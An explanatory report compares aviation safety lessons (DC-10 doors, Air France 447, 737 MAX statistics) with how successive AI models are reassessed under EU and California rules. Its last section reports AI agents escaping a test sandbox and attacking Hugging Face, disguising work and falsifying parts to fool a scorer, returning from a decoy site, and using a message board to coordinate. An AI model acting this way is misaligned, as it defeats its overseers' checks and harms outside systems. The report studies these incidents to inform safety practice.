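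Two accidents are a small sample, so the true rate could be well above or below 7. The Poisson distribution describes how many rare, independent events chance will produce when their average rate is fixed. By that measure, a count of two is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by 0.281 million departures gives

0.86 to 26 fatal accidents per million departures

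The same calculation for the 737NG gives a rate of 0.04 to 0.17. Even the lowest plausible rate for the MAX is about five times the highest plausible rate for the 737NG. If the MAX had been as safe as the 737NG, the chance of at least two fatal accidents in so few flights would have been about one in 3,200.

This calculation is biased because the count stopped at the second accident. Correcting for this halves the best estimate to about 3.6 per million and lowers the upper limit to about 20. The lower limit stays at 0.86, so the conclusion holds.

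After the Lion Air crash alone, the statistics were much less clear. If the MAX had the 737NG's fatal accident rate, the chance of at least one fatal accident by the end of 2018 was about one in 55. That is unlikely for any one type, but airlines introduce many types, and one will eventually have an early accident by bad luck. The flight recorder's trace of MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down was stronger evidence at that stage.

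Later flights will gradually make the early rate harder to see. If the MAX reaches ten million flights without another fatal accident, its lifetime rate will be 0.2 per million, close to that of an ordinary older airliner. Boeing's 2021 edition is therefore more useful here than its *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which adds five years of data.

### Whether new types crash more often at first

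Several airliner types had multiple fatal accidents in their first years of service. The 707 had nine in its first five years, according to Allianz. Four 727s crashed on approach within about two years of the type's first passenger service, and the A320 had three fatal accidents in less than four years. Allianz concluded that accident and failure rates are higher when aircraft are new and again near the end of their design lives.

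The published evidence for this pattern is thin. Allianz's study includes a chart of accident rates by years in service, much like one Boeing published in 2002. In *Are new airliners less safe than older the two first years*, an online discussion of Allianz's chart, one participant noted that the newest generation's rate was high for the first year or two and then dropped sharply. Others replied that the numbers were too small to support a conclusion. A rate based on few flights can be misleadingly high or low, so this objection weakens the chart as evidence but doesn't disprove the early peak.

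Allianz also seems to have misread a figure when it says that piston-engined airliners had 27.2 accidents per million departures in their first ten years. Boeing gives exactly that number for first-generation jets between 1992 and 2001, when most of these designs were more than 30 years old. Boeing's accident list for 2001 includes a Caravelle, a DC-8 and three 707s, which crashed or were seriously damaged in Colombia, Brazil, Liberia and Congo. The figure is therefore evidence about old aircraft and the places where they were still flying.

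In 1992 the Flight Safety Foundation suggested that the first jets' poor accident record could reflect older technology applied to a new operating environment. Piston airliners had landed more slowly, needed less runway and been easier to handle. If so, the early peak in accidents would come from a large change in how aircraft fly, and a new type that flies much like the last one might not have one.

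Many later types had no visible early peak in accidents. By the end of 2001, the A330, A340, 777, 737NG and 717 had no hull losses in Boeing's count, although the first three were fly-by-wire. By the end of 2020, the same was true of the 787, A380, A350, A220 and A320neo. The early accidents of the 707, 727, A320 and MAX are therefore weak evidence that new airliners are generally dangerous.

An early record without fatal accidents is also weak evidence that an aircraft type is safe. An airliner with a true rate of 2 fatal accidents per million flights, more than 20 times the 737NG's, would still have about a 57% chance of having no fatal accidents in as many flights as the MAX had made before the grounding.

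## Warning incidents before the accidents, and whether reporting caught them

Regulators can identify a dangerous design from its accident rate only after people have died. To act sooner, they need precursors, which are less serious events that share some of the causes of a later accident. A precursor helps prevent an accident only if people report it, understand it, and act on it before another aircraft has the same problem.

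| Later accident | Precursor | Reported? | Understood? | Action in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet cabin, 1954 | Test section cracked at a window corner in 1953 | Yes, by de Havilland's own test | No, its long life reassured engineers | No |
| Comet at Karachi, 1953 | Comet stalled on the runway at Rome in 1952 | Yes, and the Karachi captain had a briefing on it | Partly, but the official finding blamed the pilot | No |
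| DC-10 near Paris, 1974 | DC-10 lost a cargo door near Windsor in 1972 | Yes | Yes, within a month | No, the FAA left the changes voluntary |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Nine airspeed failures at Air France | Yes | The icing was, the danger to a surprised crew was not | No, new probes were just arriving |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Same fault on the same aircraft the evening before | Only in part | No | No |
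| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | Lion Air 610 | Yes | Mostly | No, pilots got instructions but the software stayed the same |

The first row is open to dispute. The FAA writes that the Comet was such new technology that there were "no precursor events", which is true if only events in service count. But the same account describes the company's test fuselage cracking at a window corner. That crack warned of the kind of failure that later occurred, and in a similar place, though engineers misread it because of the earlier overload test. The Naples accident had a precursor by any definition, because it came after the Elba accident.

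Peter Duffey, the former Comet first officer, also remembered mechanics at Heathrow replacing tailplanes because of premature cracking. He told Flight Safety Australia that this alone should have grounded the type. But the cracking he remembered was in the tailplane, so his recollection is weak evidence of a missed warning about the cabin.

### A cargo door over Windsor

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a three-engined wide-body, entered service in the early 1970s. Its cargo doors opened outward, so cabin pressure pushed them open and the latches had to hold the load. Closing a door took three steps:

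1. An electric actuator turned hooks around rollers on the door sill until the mechanism passed its centre point. Beyond that point, pressure could no longer force the hooks back.
2. A ground handler pulled down a handle, which slid a lock pin behind each latch.
3. The same handle closed a small vent door. If the latches were not fully home, the pins should have blocked the handle. The vent door would then have stayed open and kept the aircraft from pressurising.

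On 12 June 1972, a handler at Detroit could not close the rear cargo door of American Airlines Flight 96 normally and forced the handle down with his knee. The cockpit warning light went out even though the door was not fully latched. The door flew off at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The hold lost pressure at once, and the air still in the cabin pushed part of the floor down into it. This damaged the control cables that ran through the floor beams. The crew lost control of the tail engine, the rudder jammed, and the elevators became hard to move.

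The captain flew the aircraft back to Detroit, partly by varying the thrust of the two wing engines. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he had spent hours in a simulator practising how to fly the DC-10 without any hydraulic power. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, near Windsor* (1973) lists 11 minor injuries among the 67 people aboard.

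Before Windsor, three airlines had reported that the latch actuators sometimes failed to work electrically. On 30 May McDonnell Douglas issued a bulletin recommending thicker wiring, in which it described the result of these failures as flight delays. The change was optional, and American had not yet made it. A door had also blown off in a ground test in July 1970, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009).

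### What everybody knew by July 1972

The NTSB understood the problem quickly. Factory tests showed that about 120 pounds of force would stow the handle without engaging the lock pins. The force bent part of the mechanism, and the bent part could press the switch that turned off the warning light. One hard push could therefore defeat the handle, the vent door and the light, which looked like separate safeguards. If the latches were not fully closed, a pressure difference of roughly 4.5 psi was enough to shear the bolts holding the actuator.

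On 6 July the board recommended making it physically impossible to stow the handle and close the vent door unless the pins were engaged. It also recommended putting vents between the cabin and the hold, so that the floor would survive if a door failed. The FAA replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours. It added that complete venting might not be feasible.

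The FAA drafted an airworthiness directive but did not issue it. Instead, its administrator, John Shaffer, accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to modify the fleet through service bulletins, which airlines could legally ignore. The encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* calls this a "gentleman's agreement" and links it to the FAA's duty at the time to promote the industry as well as regulate it. A public directive would have helped Lockheed, whose airliner was competing for the same customers. The FAA's account also describes that competition but does not say that commercial concerns determined the decision.

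Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the cargo-door subcontractor Convair, warned his managers in writing that the proposed repairs were inadequate. Convair's contract could have made it pay for design changes requested so late, and, according to *DC-10 Case*, the company never passed the warning on to McDonnell Douglas.

### The same door near Paris

On 3 March 1974, nearly 21 months after Windsor, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. The man who closed the rear cargo door had noticed nothing unusual. At about 11,000 feet the door came off and the floor collapsed, severing the control cables to the tail. The aircraft hit a forest 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people aboard.

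The technical sequence was almost the same as at Windsor, but the floor carried a heavier load, which a French-language display by the BEA gives as the reason the outcomes differed. The Windsor incident had looked survivable partly because the cabin was nearly empty and the captain was unusually well prepared, neither of which was part of the aircraft's design.

One of the 1972 bulletins called for a support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. The Turkish aircraft's records listed the plate as fitted before delivery, but McDonnell Douglas had not fitted it. Somebody had also misadjusted the lock pins and the warning switch. Nobody checked the pins through the window provided, which was too small to be of much use.

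The FAA doubts that a directive would have prevented the crash, because the false records would have satisfied an inspector. That is a fair point about this aircraft if the directive had only made the existing bulletins compulsory. But the NTSB knew about those bulletins in 1972 and had asked for more. It noted in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) that the FAA's first mandatory action on the door, days after the Paris crash, still did not fully meet that request. A properly vented floor might have saved the aircraft even with the plate missing and the records wrong.

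The French commission reached a similar view. It found the earlier modifications insufficient and incomplete, according to the BEA's summary in *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*. The commission wanted authorities to use mandatory directives whenever safety was at stake.

The FAA acted within weeks of the Paris crash. Its *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975) records the order, which required airlines to make the 1972 modifications before the next flight and have a trained person check the lock pins before each departure. Airlines had until 1 July 1974 to install a redesigned lock that McDonnell Douglas had offered since October 1973. The FAA later ordered stronger or better-vented floors on all wide-body airliners in service.

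The FAA did not review the door systems of other airliners until 1989, when a United Airlines 747 lost a cargo door and nine passengers were swept out. There had been a warning incident on a Pan Am 747 in 1987, and the NTSB listed Boeing's and the FAA's slow response to it as a contributing factor in the United accident.

### Airspeed failures before Air France 447

Reports of iced probes reached the people who could act on them. Nine Air France crews had reported losing reliable airspeed in cruise, according to *Pilot Error?*, aviation journalist Negroni's commentary on the BEA report. Two captains had called the failure confusing or destabilising. Air France took the reports to Airbus, which replied that no solution could totally eliminate the risk of probe icing.

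A newer probe existed. A post in JetPhotos' *Air France plane missing*, an online discussion, dates Airbus's bulletin about it to September 2007 and quotes a claim of better resistance to icing. Airbus left the decision to the airlines, as Grüninger and Norgren (2017), in *Safety Sense*, point out. The last weeks appear in a passage of the BEA report quoted on the pilots' forum PPRuNe (2012):

- On 19 May 2009 Air France stopped monitoring the incidents as an open problem, because it had decided to replace the probes.
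- On 26 May the first batch arrived.
- On 30 May mechanics modified the first aircraft.
- On 1 June the aircraft flying as Flight 447 crashed with its old probes.

The warning system's failure was more than a delay of a few days. Replacing probes takes time, and if Airbus was right, even prompt replacement would have reduced icing without ending it. The reports also contained a second warning, that the earlier crews had not applied the published procedure either. New probes did nothing about that, but Air France closed the file once they were on order, treating the problem as one of hardware.

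### The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018

The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty angle-of-attack sensor. According to the reconstruction by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, the captain's stick shaker started at take-off and continued to Jakarta. He compared his instruments with the standby set, decided his own were wrong, and gave control to the first officer. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, and the first officer found the control column too heavy to hold.

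The captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he left it off and the crew trimmed by hand. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit and could help them spot problems. They had found the right remedy without knowing that MCAS existed. They continued to Jakarta instead of landing at the nearest suitable airport.

The captain recorded in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the elevator feel system had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker or that he had needed to switch off the trim. In a separate electronic report to the airline, he wrote that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction, which was the closest anyone came to describing MCAS.

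The engineer at Jakarta, working from the log, flushed parts of the air data system and cleaned an electrical connector. His ground tests showed no fault, and nobody rechecked the new angle-of-attack sensor. The next crew took off in the morning without knowing that the previous one had flown most of the way with the trim switched off. KNKT listed the missing log entries among the accident's contributing factors.

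A fuller entry would probably have kept the aircraft on the ground, or at least given the next crew the remedy. But the captain's manuals did not mention MCAS, so he could not identify the fault in his entry and could reasonably have taken the trim problem for a side effect of bad airspeed data.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that pointed pilots to the runaway stabiliser procedure. It also used its standard method, called TARAM, to estimate how many more MAX aircraft would crash if Boeing never changed the software. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the result in December 2019. In outline,

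expected accidents = flight hours over the fleet's life × sensor failures per hour × chance that a crew fails to recover

The FAA assumed that the fleet would eventually reach about 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would mishandle a sensor failure. On those assumptions it estimated about 15 fatal accidents, which implies about 1,500 sensor failures.

Fifteen crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft. The FAA let it fly because the figure covered decades without a fix, and it expected new software within months. A rough calculation shows how small the interim risk looked. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 accidents means one in about 9,600 aircraft-years. Some 300 MAX aircraft, flying for the four and a half months between the two crashes, add up to roughly 110 aircraft-years:

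110 / 9,600 ≈ 0.011

or a chance of about 1%. The directive was supposed to reduce it further.

The FAA's estimate depended on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. When the FAA made that estimate, two crews had met the fault and one had lost the aircraft. Two flights are a tiny sample, and a biased one because the crash drew attention to the fault, but they gave no support to a figure as low as 1%. If one crew in three failed, the same calculation would give about a 31% chance of a crash in those months, which few regulators would have accepted.

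Congress later asked the National Academies to review TARAM. Their 2022 review recommended using better data, stating uncertainty explicitly and accounting better for human performance. These recommendations make sense in this case, because the FAA's managers would have learned much more from a range of 1% to 31% than they did from a single number.

### What reports and flight data can each detect

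One of the two main ways airlines and authorities now collect warnings is voluntary reporting, in which pilots, mechanics and controllers describe events in their own words. NASA has run the best-known American system for the FAA since 1976. NASA runs it because few pilots would admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

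In routine flight-data monitoring, software searches recordings from ordinary flights for values outside chosen limits, such as a steep descent near the ground or a stall warning, and analysts look for patterns.

Crew reports can explain why a crew was confused, which flight recorders can't measure, but they omit whatever the crew did not notice or think worth mentioning. Flight data include those events, but people find them only if someone has set the software to detect them and reads the output soon enough. The recorder on the Lion Air aircraft captured the stick shaker, the disagreeing sensors and every trim movement on 28 October. Comparing these data with the log would have shown what the log left out, but the aircraft flew again the next morning.

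Neither method would have helped much with the DC-10. By the summer of 1972 the NTSB, the FAA, McDonnell Douglas and Convair all had the essential information, but nobody made a fix compulsory.

### Warnings that led to nothing

All six rows of the table end in "no" because investigators looked for precursors after an accident. Warnings rarely become famous if people heeded them in time or if ignoring them did no harm. A reader in June 1972 would have seen the DC-10 wiring bulletin as one of many notices about delays.

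A fairer test counts every event of the same kind, whether or not an accident followed. Boeing's records include 29 earlier flights with false stall warnings on 737s without MCAS. None of these flights is known to have ended in a crash, so demanding a grounding after any one of them would have been wrong.

A short run of harmless events proves as little as a short clean test, though. If p is the chance that an airspeed failure ends in a fatal accident, the 95% upper bound after the thirteen that the BEA studied in detail comes from

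(1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.21

The record before Flight 447 was therefore consistent with one failure in five being fatal. The real figure was probably much lower, but the harmless events were not enough to establish that.

Even a long record of earlier incidents would have misled people about the danger on the 737. The 29 flights showed how often the sensor or its warning malfunctioned, and how crews coped when the result was mostly noise and conflicting readings. Once Boeing connected the sensor to the stabiliser, the same fault could bring the aircraft down, so the earlier outcomes no longer indicated how dangerous the fault was.

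## When a new AI model has to be assessed afresh

The FAA treated the 737 MAX as a version of an old aircraft, and that decision affected what Boeing had to examine again. AI companies face a similar decision every few months. Whether an upgrade gets a new name doesn't reliably show how much the model's behavior has changed.

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company first trains the model on an enormous amount of text and other data, a stage called pre-training. Smaller rounds of training then improve particular skills and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. It is most useful to define a model generation as all the versions built on one pre-training run, because later versions then correspond roughly to derivatives of an aircraft.

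Within a generation, a company can change what the model does in at least four ways.

| Change | Are the weights different? | What earlier tests still cover |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | Nothing with certainty |
| New tools, such as a web browser | No | Answers given without the tools |
| Longer runs without supervision | No | Short runs |
| Different filters around the model | No | What the model can do, but not what users can get from it |

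Longer runs are more likely to include a harmful step, though they look like the most harmless of these changes. Suppose a model takes a harmful step once in 1,000 hours of work on average (an invented figure). A one-hour run then has a 0.1% chance of including one, and an eight-hour run about 0.8%, even if the model behaves no worse in the eighth hour than in the first. One-hour tests cannot show whether its behavior gets worse in later hours.

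### The European rules

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

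The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat each large pre-training run as the start of a new model. Anything the original developer does to the model afterwards, however much it changes the model, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The developer must still assess systemic risks continuously and keep its documentation up to date.

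A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company takes on a developer's duties if its modification takes more than a third of the compute (number of operations) used to train the original. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that this test never applies to the original developer.

A third is a great deal. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data. If a modification leaves the number of weights unchanged, then

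compute of modification / compute of original ≈ new data / original data

For a model trained on 15 trillion words, the second company would have to train it on another 5 trillion. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold now. It chose a relative test to treat small and large models equally, and expects more modifications to reach the threshold as companies use more compute on them.

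Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, though. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can remove a model's built-in safeguards, and that thresholds based on training compute leave out inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts or reason for longer.

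### A code that lists the changes

The guidelines specify who has duties, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more useful on what a company should do after a change. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted this voluntary code for the EU, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Under the code, a company runs a full risk assessment before it first releases a model with systemic risk. It must do so again if it has reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The examples include:

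- further training, additional tools or more inference compute that materially change what the model can do;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other products;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- better test methods, or other developments that suggest the earlier assessment was wrong.

If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. There are exceptions, such as when a more capable model is less than a month away.

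This is a better trigger than the one the FAA had for the MAX under the changed product rule. Under the code, the test is whether the argument for safety still holds, whatever has changed. Such a rule would have required Boeing to reopen its assessment when it gave the unchanged angle-of-attack sensor a new function, provided somebody had noticed that the old argument no longer held.

The code also has a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor increases that add no material risk), and no known difference would materially increase the risk. The company then doesn't need independent outside evaluators, which the code otherwise requires unless the company has searched for qualified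 ones and found none.

Most upgrades at the frontier will probably fail the benchmark condition, since companies release them because they are more capable. The new model must also be compared with one that has been through the full process or was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The first option seems to prevent a long chain of small upgrades, each judged only against the last. The second is weaker because it allows comparison with some older models that have not had the full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think them unsafe.

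### California

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review, and puts its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

The company largely decides what counts as substantial. The larger developers must publish a safety framework, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says must include any criteria that would trigger updates and required disclosures. The framework must also describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, according to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm.

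Internal use matters because a company may work with a model for months before releasing it to the public. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) says larger developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Aircraft manufacturers have no real equivalent, because an airliner can't carry much traffic before it is certified.

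### Who can stop a release

Some people want a regulator to approve each frontier model in advance. *Certified Safe*, a detailed proposal from 2024, is modeled mainly on the FAA's type certification. A company would need permission before starting a training run above some large compute threshold. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. The table compares this proposal with the rules already in force.

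| Rule | What triggers an assessment | Who assesses | Evidence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, original developer | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, then a continuous duty | The company | Evaluations, risk assessment, current documentation | No approval beforehand; fines and recalls |
| AI Act, another company's modification | More than a third of the original training compute | The modifying company | Documents on the modification; a risk assessment too if the original had systemic risk | Same |
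| EU code, voluntary | A change that materially undermines the safety argument | The company, usually with outside evaluators | Updated report to the AI Office | The company must first reduce any risk it finds unacceptable |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The company | Public transparency report | No approval beforehand |
| *Certified Safe*, proposal | Planned training compute above a threshold | The company runs experiments and the regulator checks them | Results for every agreed requirement | The regulator, before training and before release |

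The main difference from aviation is in the last column. Boeing could not deliver a MAX until the FAA approved the design, but an AI company in Europe or California can release an upgrade on its own judgement. The Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It seems in no hurry to use these powers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them.

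### One upgrade under these rules

Suppose a company trained version 5 of a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and now wants to release version 5.1. The company has used another 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train the model to write software, let it run programs on a customer's computer, and extended its longest unsupervised run from one hour to eight.

The additional training is 2% of the original, so another company making the same change would stay far below the one-third threshold. For the original developer, version 5.1 is legally the same model as version 5. However, the upgrade involves all three changes named in the first example above, and under the EU code the company has to complete a full assessment before release if it judges the effect material. In California, it would have to publish a new report if the modification counted as substantial under its own criteria.

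Both answers depend on the company's judgement of how much has changed. Boeing made a similar judgement when it expanded MCAS without updating the safety assessment.

The company must then decide which tests to repeat. The code lets it keep any part of the earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". It needs new tests for the new tool and for eight-hour runs, because version 5 could not use the tool or run for that long. It is harder to decide whether to repeat tests that seem unrelated to the upgrade, such as a test of whether the model refuses to help someone make a biological weapon. The company trained version 5.1 only on software, but that training may have changed weights that also affect refusals.

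Say version 5 refused in all of 3,000 trials. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on requests like these was below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the company repeats only 300 trials on version 5.1 and again sees no failure, those trials alone show only that the rate is below about 1%. To claim the lower figure, the company has to assume that the upgrade left refusals unchanged, which is what the repeat was supposed to test. Software can easily rerun 3,000 automated trials, so the company has little excuse not to repeat them all. Trials that need human experts are much slower, so the company will be most tempted to carry over old results for those.

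### Whether to examine every version

Supporters of approval before release argue that competition pushes companies to skimp on safety and that outsiders know too little to judge the companies' claims. *Certified Safe* adds that there are few models to regulate, because few companies can afford to train one. The chairs who oversaw the safety part of the EU code similarly expected only about 5 to 15 companies to face the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

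Even a few companies can produce many versions. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. Teams can work in parallel, but a company that adjusts its model every week could not wait four weeks for each adjustment to be evaluated. *Certified Safe* itself lists regulatory burden among its five main difficulties, along with writing requirements that are specific and complete enough.

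Delay can also make people less safe if the new version repairs a fault. Let h be the harm that the unrepaired fault does each day, p the chance that the new version contains a serious new fault, c the chance that a review catches it, and L the harm it would otherwise do. A 28-day review prevents more harm than it causes only if

p × c × L > 28 × h

With p = 1% and c = 50%, L has to be more than 5,600 times h. For an urgent repair to a model under attack, that is a demanding condition, and insisting on a full review first could well do more harm than good. But if the upgrade only makes the model more capable, h is close to zero in safety terms, and almost any competent review is worth the wait. (The delay still costs the company money and its customers a better product.)

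So the objection to re-examining every version is strong for repairs but weak for most of the upgrades companies advertise. A workable rule would let a company release a narrow repair quickly and finish the assessment afterwards, but would delay new capabilities, tools and longer runs until the tests are done. Companies would then have a reason to describe upgrades as repairs, so somebody outside the company would need to check the description. Repairs can also go wrong, so an AI company should keep the old version ready, as most airlines needed their old software after the A320 warning of November 2025.

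*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between one large review and constant re-examination. Independent auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. They would also review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in between. The auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when an assumption stopped being true. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The plan's weakness, which they acknowledge, is that it needs many more qualified auditors and much deeper access to companies than exist today.

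### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation regulators have to answer the same question when a manufacturer wants to put a learned model into an aircraft, and they have so far moved slowly. According to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025), EASA set up a task force in 2018 and published its first usable guidance in December 2021, for the lowest of three levels of machine learning. In 2023 it proposed guidance that added the second level. EASA's first plan set 2028 as the date for guidance on the third level, in which machines act without human intervention.

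The manufacturer normally freezes the learned model before approval, so it does not keep learning in flight. The authority and the airline then have the same model, and any retraining is a change to an approved design that somebody has to justify. The change in the first row of the table of changes therefore does not occur in everyday service, but improvements and repairs take longer.

A company that makes general-purpose AI could freeze a version's weights in the same way, which would benefit customers who need predictable behaviour. The other three rows of the table would still apply. MCAS's software had not changed when a false sensor reading made it dangerous. Likewise, a frozen model with a new tool, or with eight hours to work instead of one, can get into situations that nobody tested.

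## Where aviation's experience applies to successive AI models, and where it does not

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI models that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

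This was one incident at one company, and it injured nobody. But investigators published enough detail to check most of aviation's lessons against it.

### Testing what people will use

De Havilland's test cabin and the 787's test battery both differed from those in service, but neither could react to being tested. An AI model can recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. If it does, a clean result proves little, and repeating the test thousands of times does not remove the bias.

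In 2026, agents recognised tests and acted on what they inferred. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the July agents' written reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the code that counted as proof of success, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents still spent days looking for ways to disguise their work, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified parts.

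*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), an essay on a personal website, describes a second case. In October the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and they began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but the agents twice recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

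Both cases show that a model's behaviour can depend on how it interprets the test, even when that interpretation is wrong. They don't prove that models behave better when they recognise a test, since these agents behaved badly anyway. The 3/n rule assumes that trials resemble service, and testers can't take that for granted with a model that reacts to the trial.

Like de Havilland's tests of the Comet, the July tests differed from ordinary use, but they overstated the danger to customers, whereas de Havilland's had hidden the danger to passengers. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it gave a model the instructions and software that its customers' version has, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. But the version without safeguards did the damage, and companies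 have to test that version as something in real use because they use it themselves.

### Learning from long service

Airbus's four generations of airliner entered service 12, 16 and 8 years apart. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the median time an AI model spent at the top of its capability index was about seven weeks. The gaps between aircraft generations were 60 to 120 times as long.

A new leading AI model may be more like a new version of an existing airliner than a new generation of airliners. But even the 737 went through only four main versions in the fifty years to 2017. ICAO encourages a final accident report within twelve months. At a rate of one new leading model every seven weeks, about seven more would have taken the lead in that time.

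Two things make up for some of the lost time. Popular software is used far more often than an airliner flies, so common failures show up sooner. Computers also record what agents do in great detail, which allowed OpenAI to publish its report on the July attack just over five weeks after linking its agents to it. Neither helps much with harm that takes months to appear, as fatigue did in the Comet.

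Companies can also carry lessons from one model to the next by turning failures into tests. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes doing this after an earlier model misbehaved. It found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents also made the model safer in use. Britain did much the same when it wrote the lesson of the Comet's test section into its aviation rules.

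AI models can inherit bad habits from earlier ones, too. During training, OpenAI's agents sometimes received a reward after completing a task in a forbidden way, which made them more likely to try it again. The agents that set up a message board during the July tests came from a model that had trained while agents were already using an earlier board. A design fault can also survive into the next version of an aircraft, but the new version doesn't get better at exploiting it.

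### Increasing exposure in stages

Regulators allowed twin-engine airliners, in steps, to fly farther from airports, and they could count engine failures as they did so. OpenAI's July article describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. The company similarly began by allowing only limited, monitored internal use of it.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal chat service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to post them on a public website. After an hour, the model found a gap in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. The staged approach worked in this case. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

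How much a stage can prove depends on how large the next one is. Suppose a model completes n uses without a particular failure, and the next stage has k times as many. By the 3/n rule, the number of failures to expect in that stage could be as high as

(3 / n) × (k × n) = 3k

Doubling the number of uses therefore risks about six failures. Going from a thousand users to a million in one step risks 3,000 over the same period, however carefully the company watched the first thousand. The calculation also assumes that the early users resemble the later ones and that somebody notices every failure.

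The use of a new AI model can grow much faster than a fleet of airliners, because each additional aircraft has to be built. The 737 MAX made 281,000 flights before it was grounded. If a million people each used a new model ten times a day, they would reach that number of uses in about 40 minutes.

Even small steps would not have prevented the July attack, which happened before any release of the research model. An agent's exposure includes the company's own tests, so each stage has to limit its tools, network access and run length as well as the number of customers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has adopted one such limit and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

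### Relying on people to catch the fault

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement within three seconds and correct it fully. OpenAI's staff had far more time but, like the pilots, did not recognise the fault they faced.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the cyber tests and saw that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. The people leading incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant.

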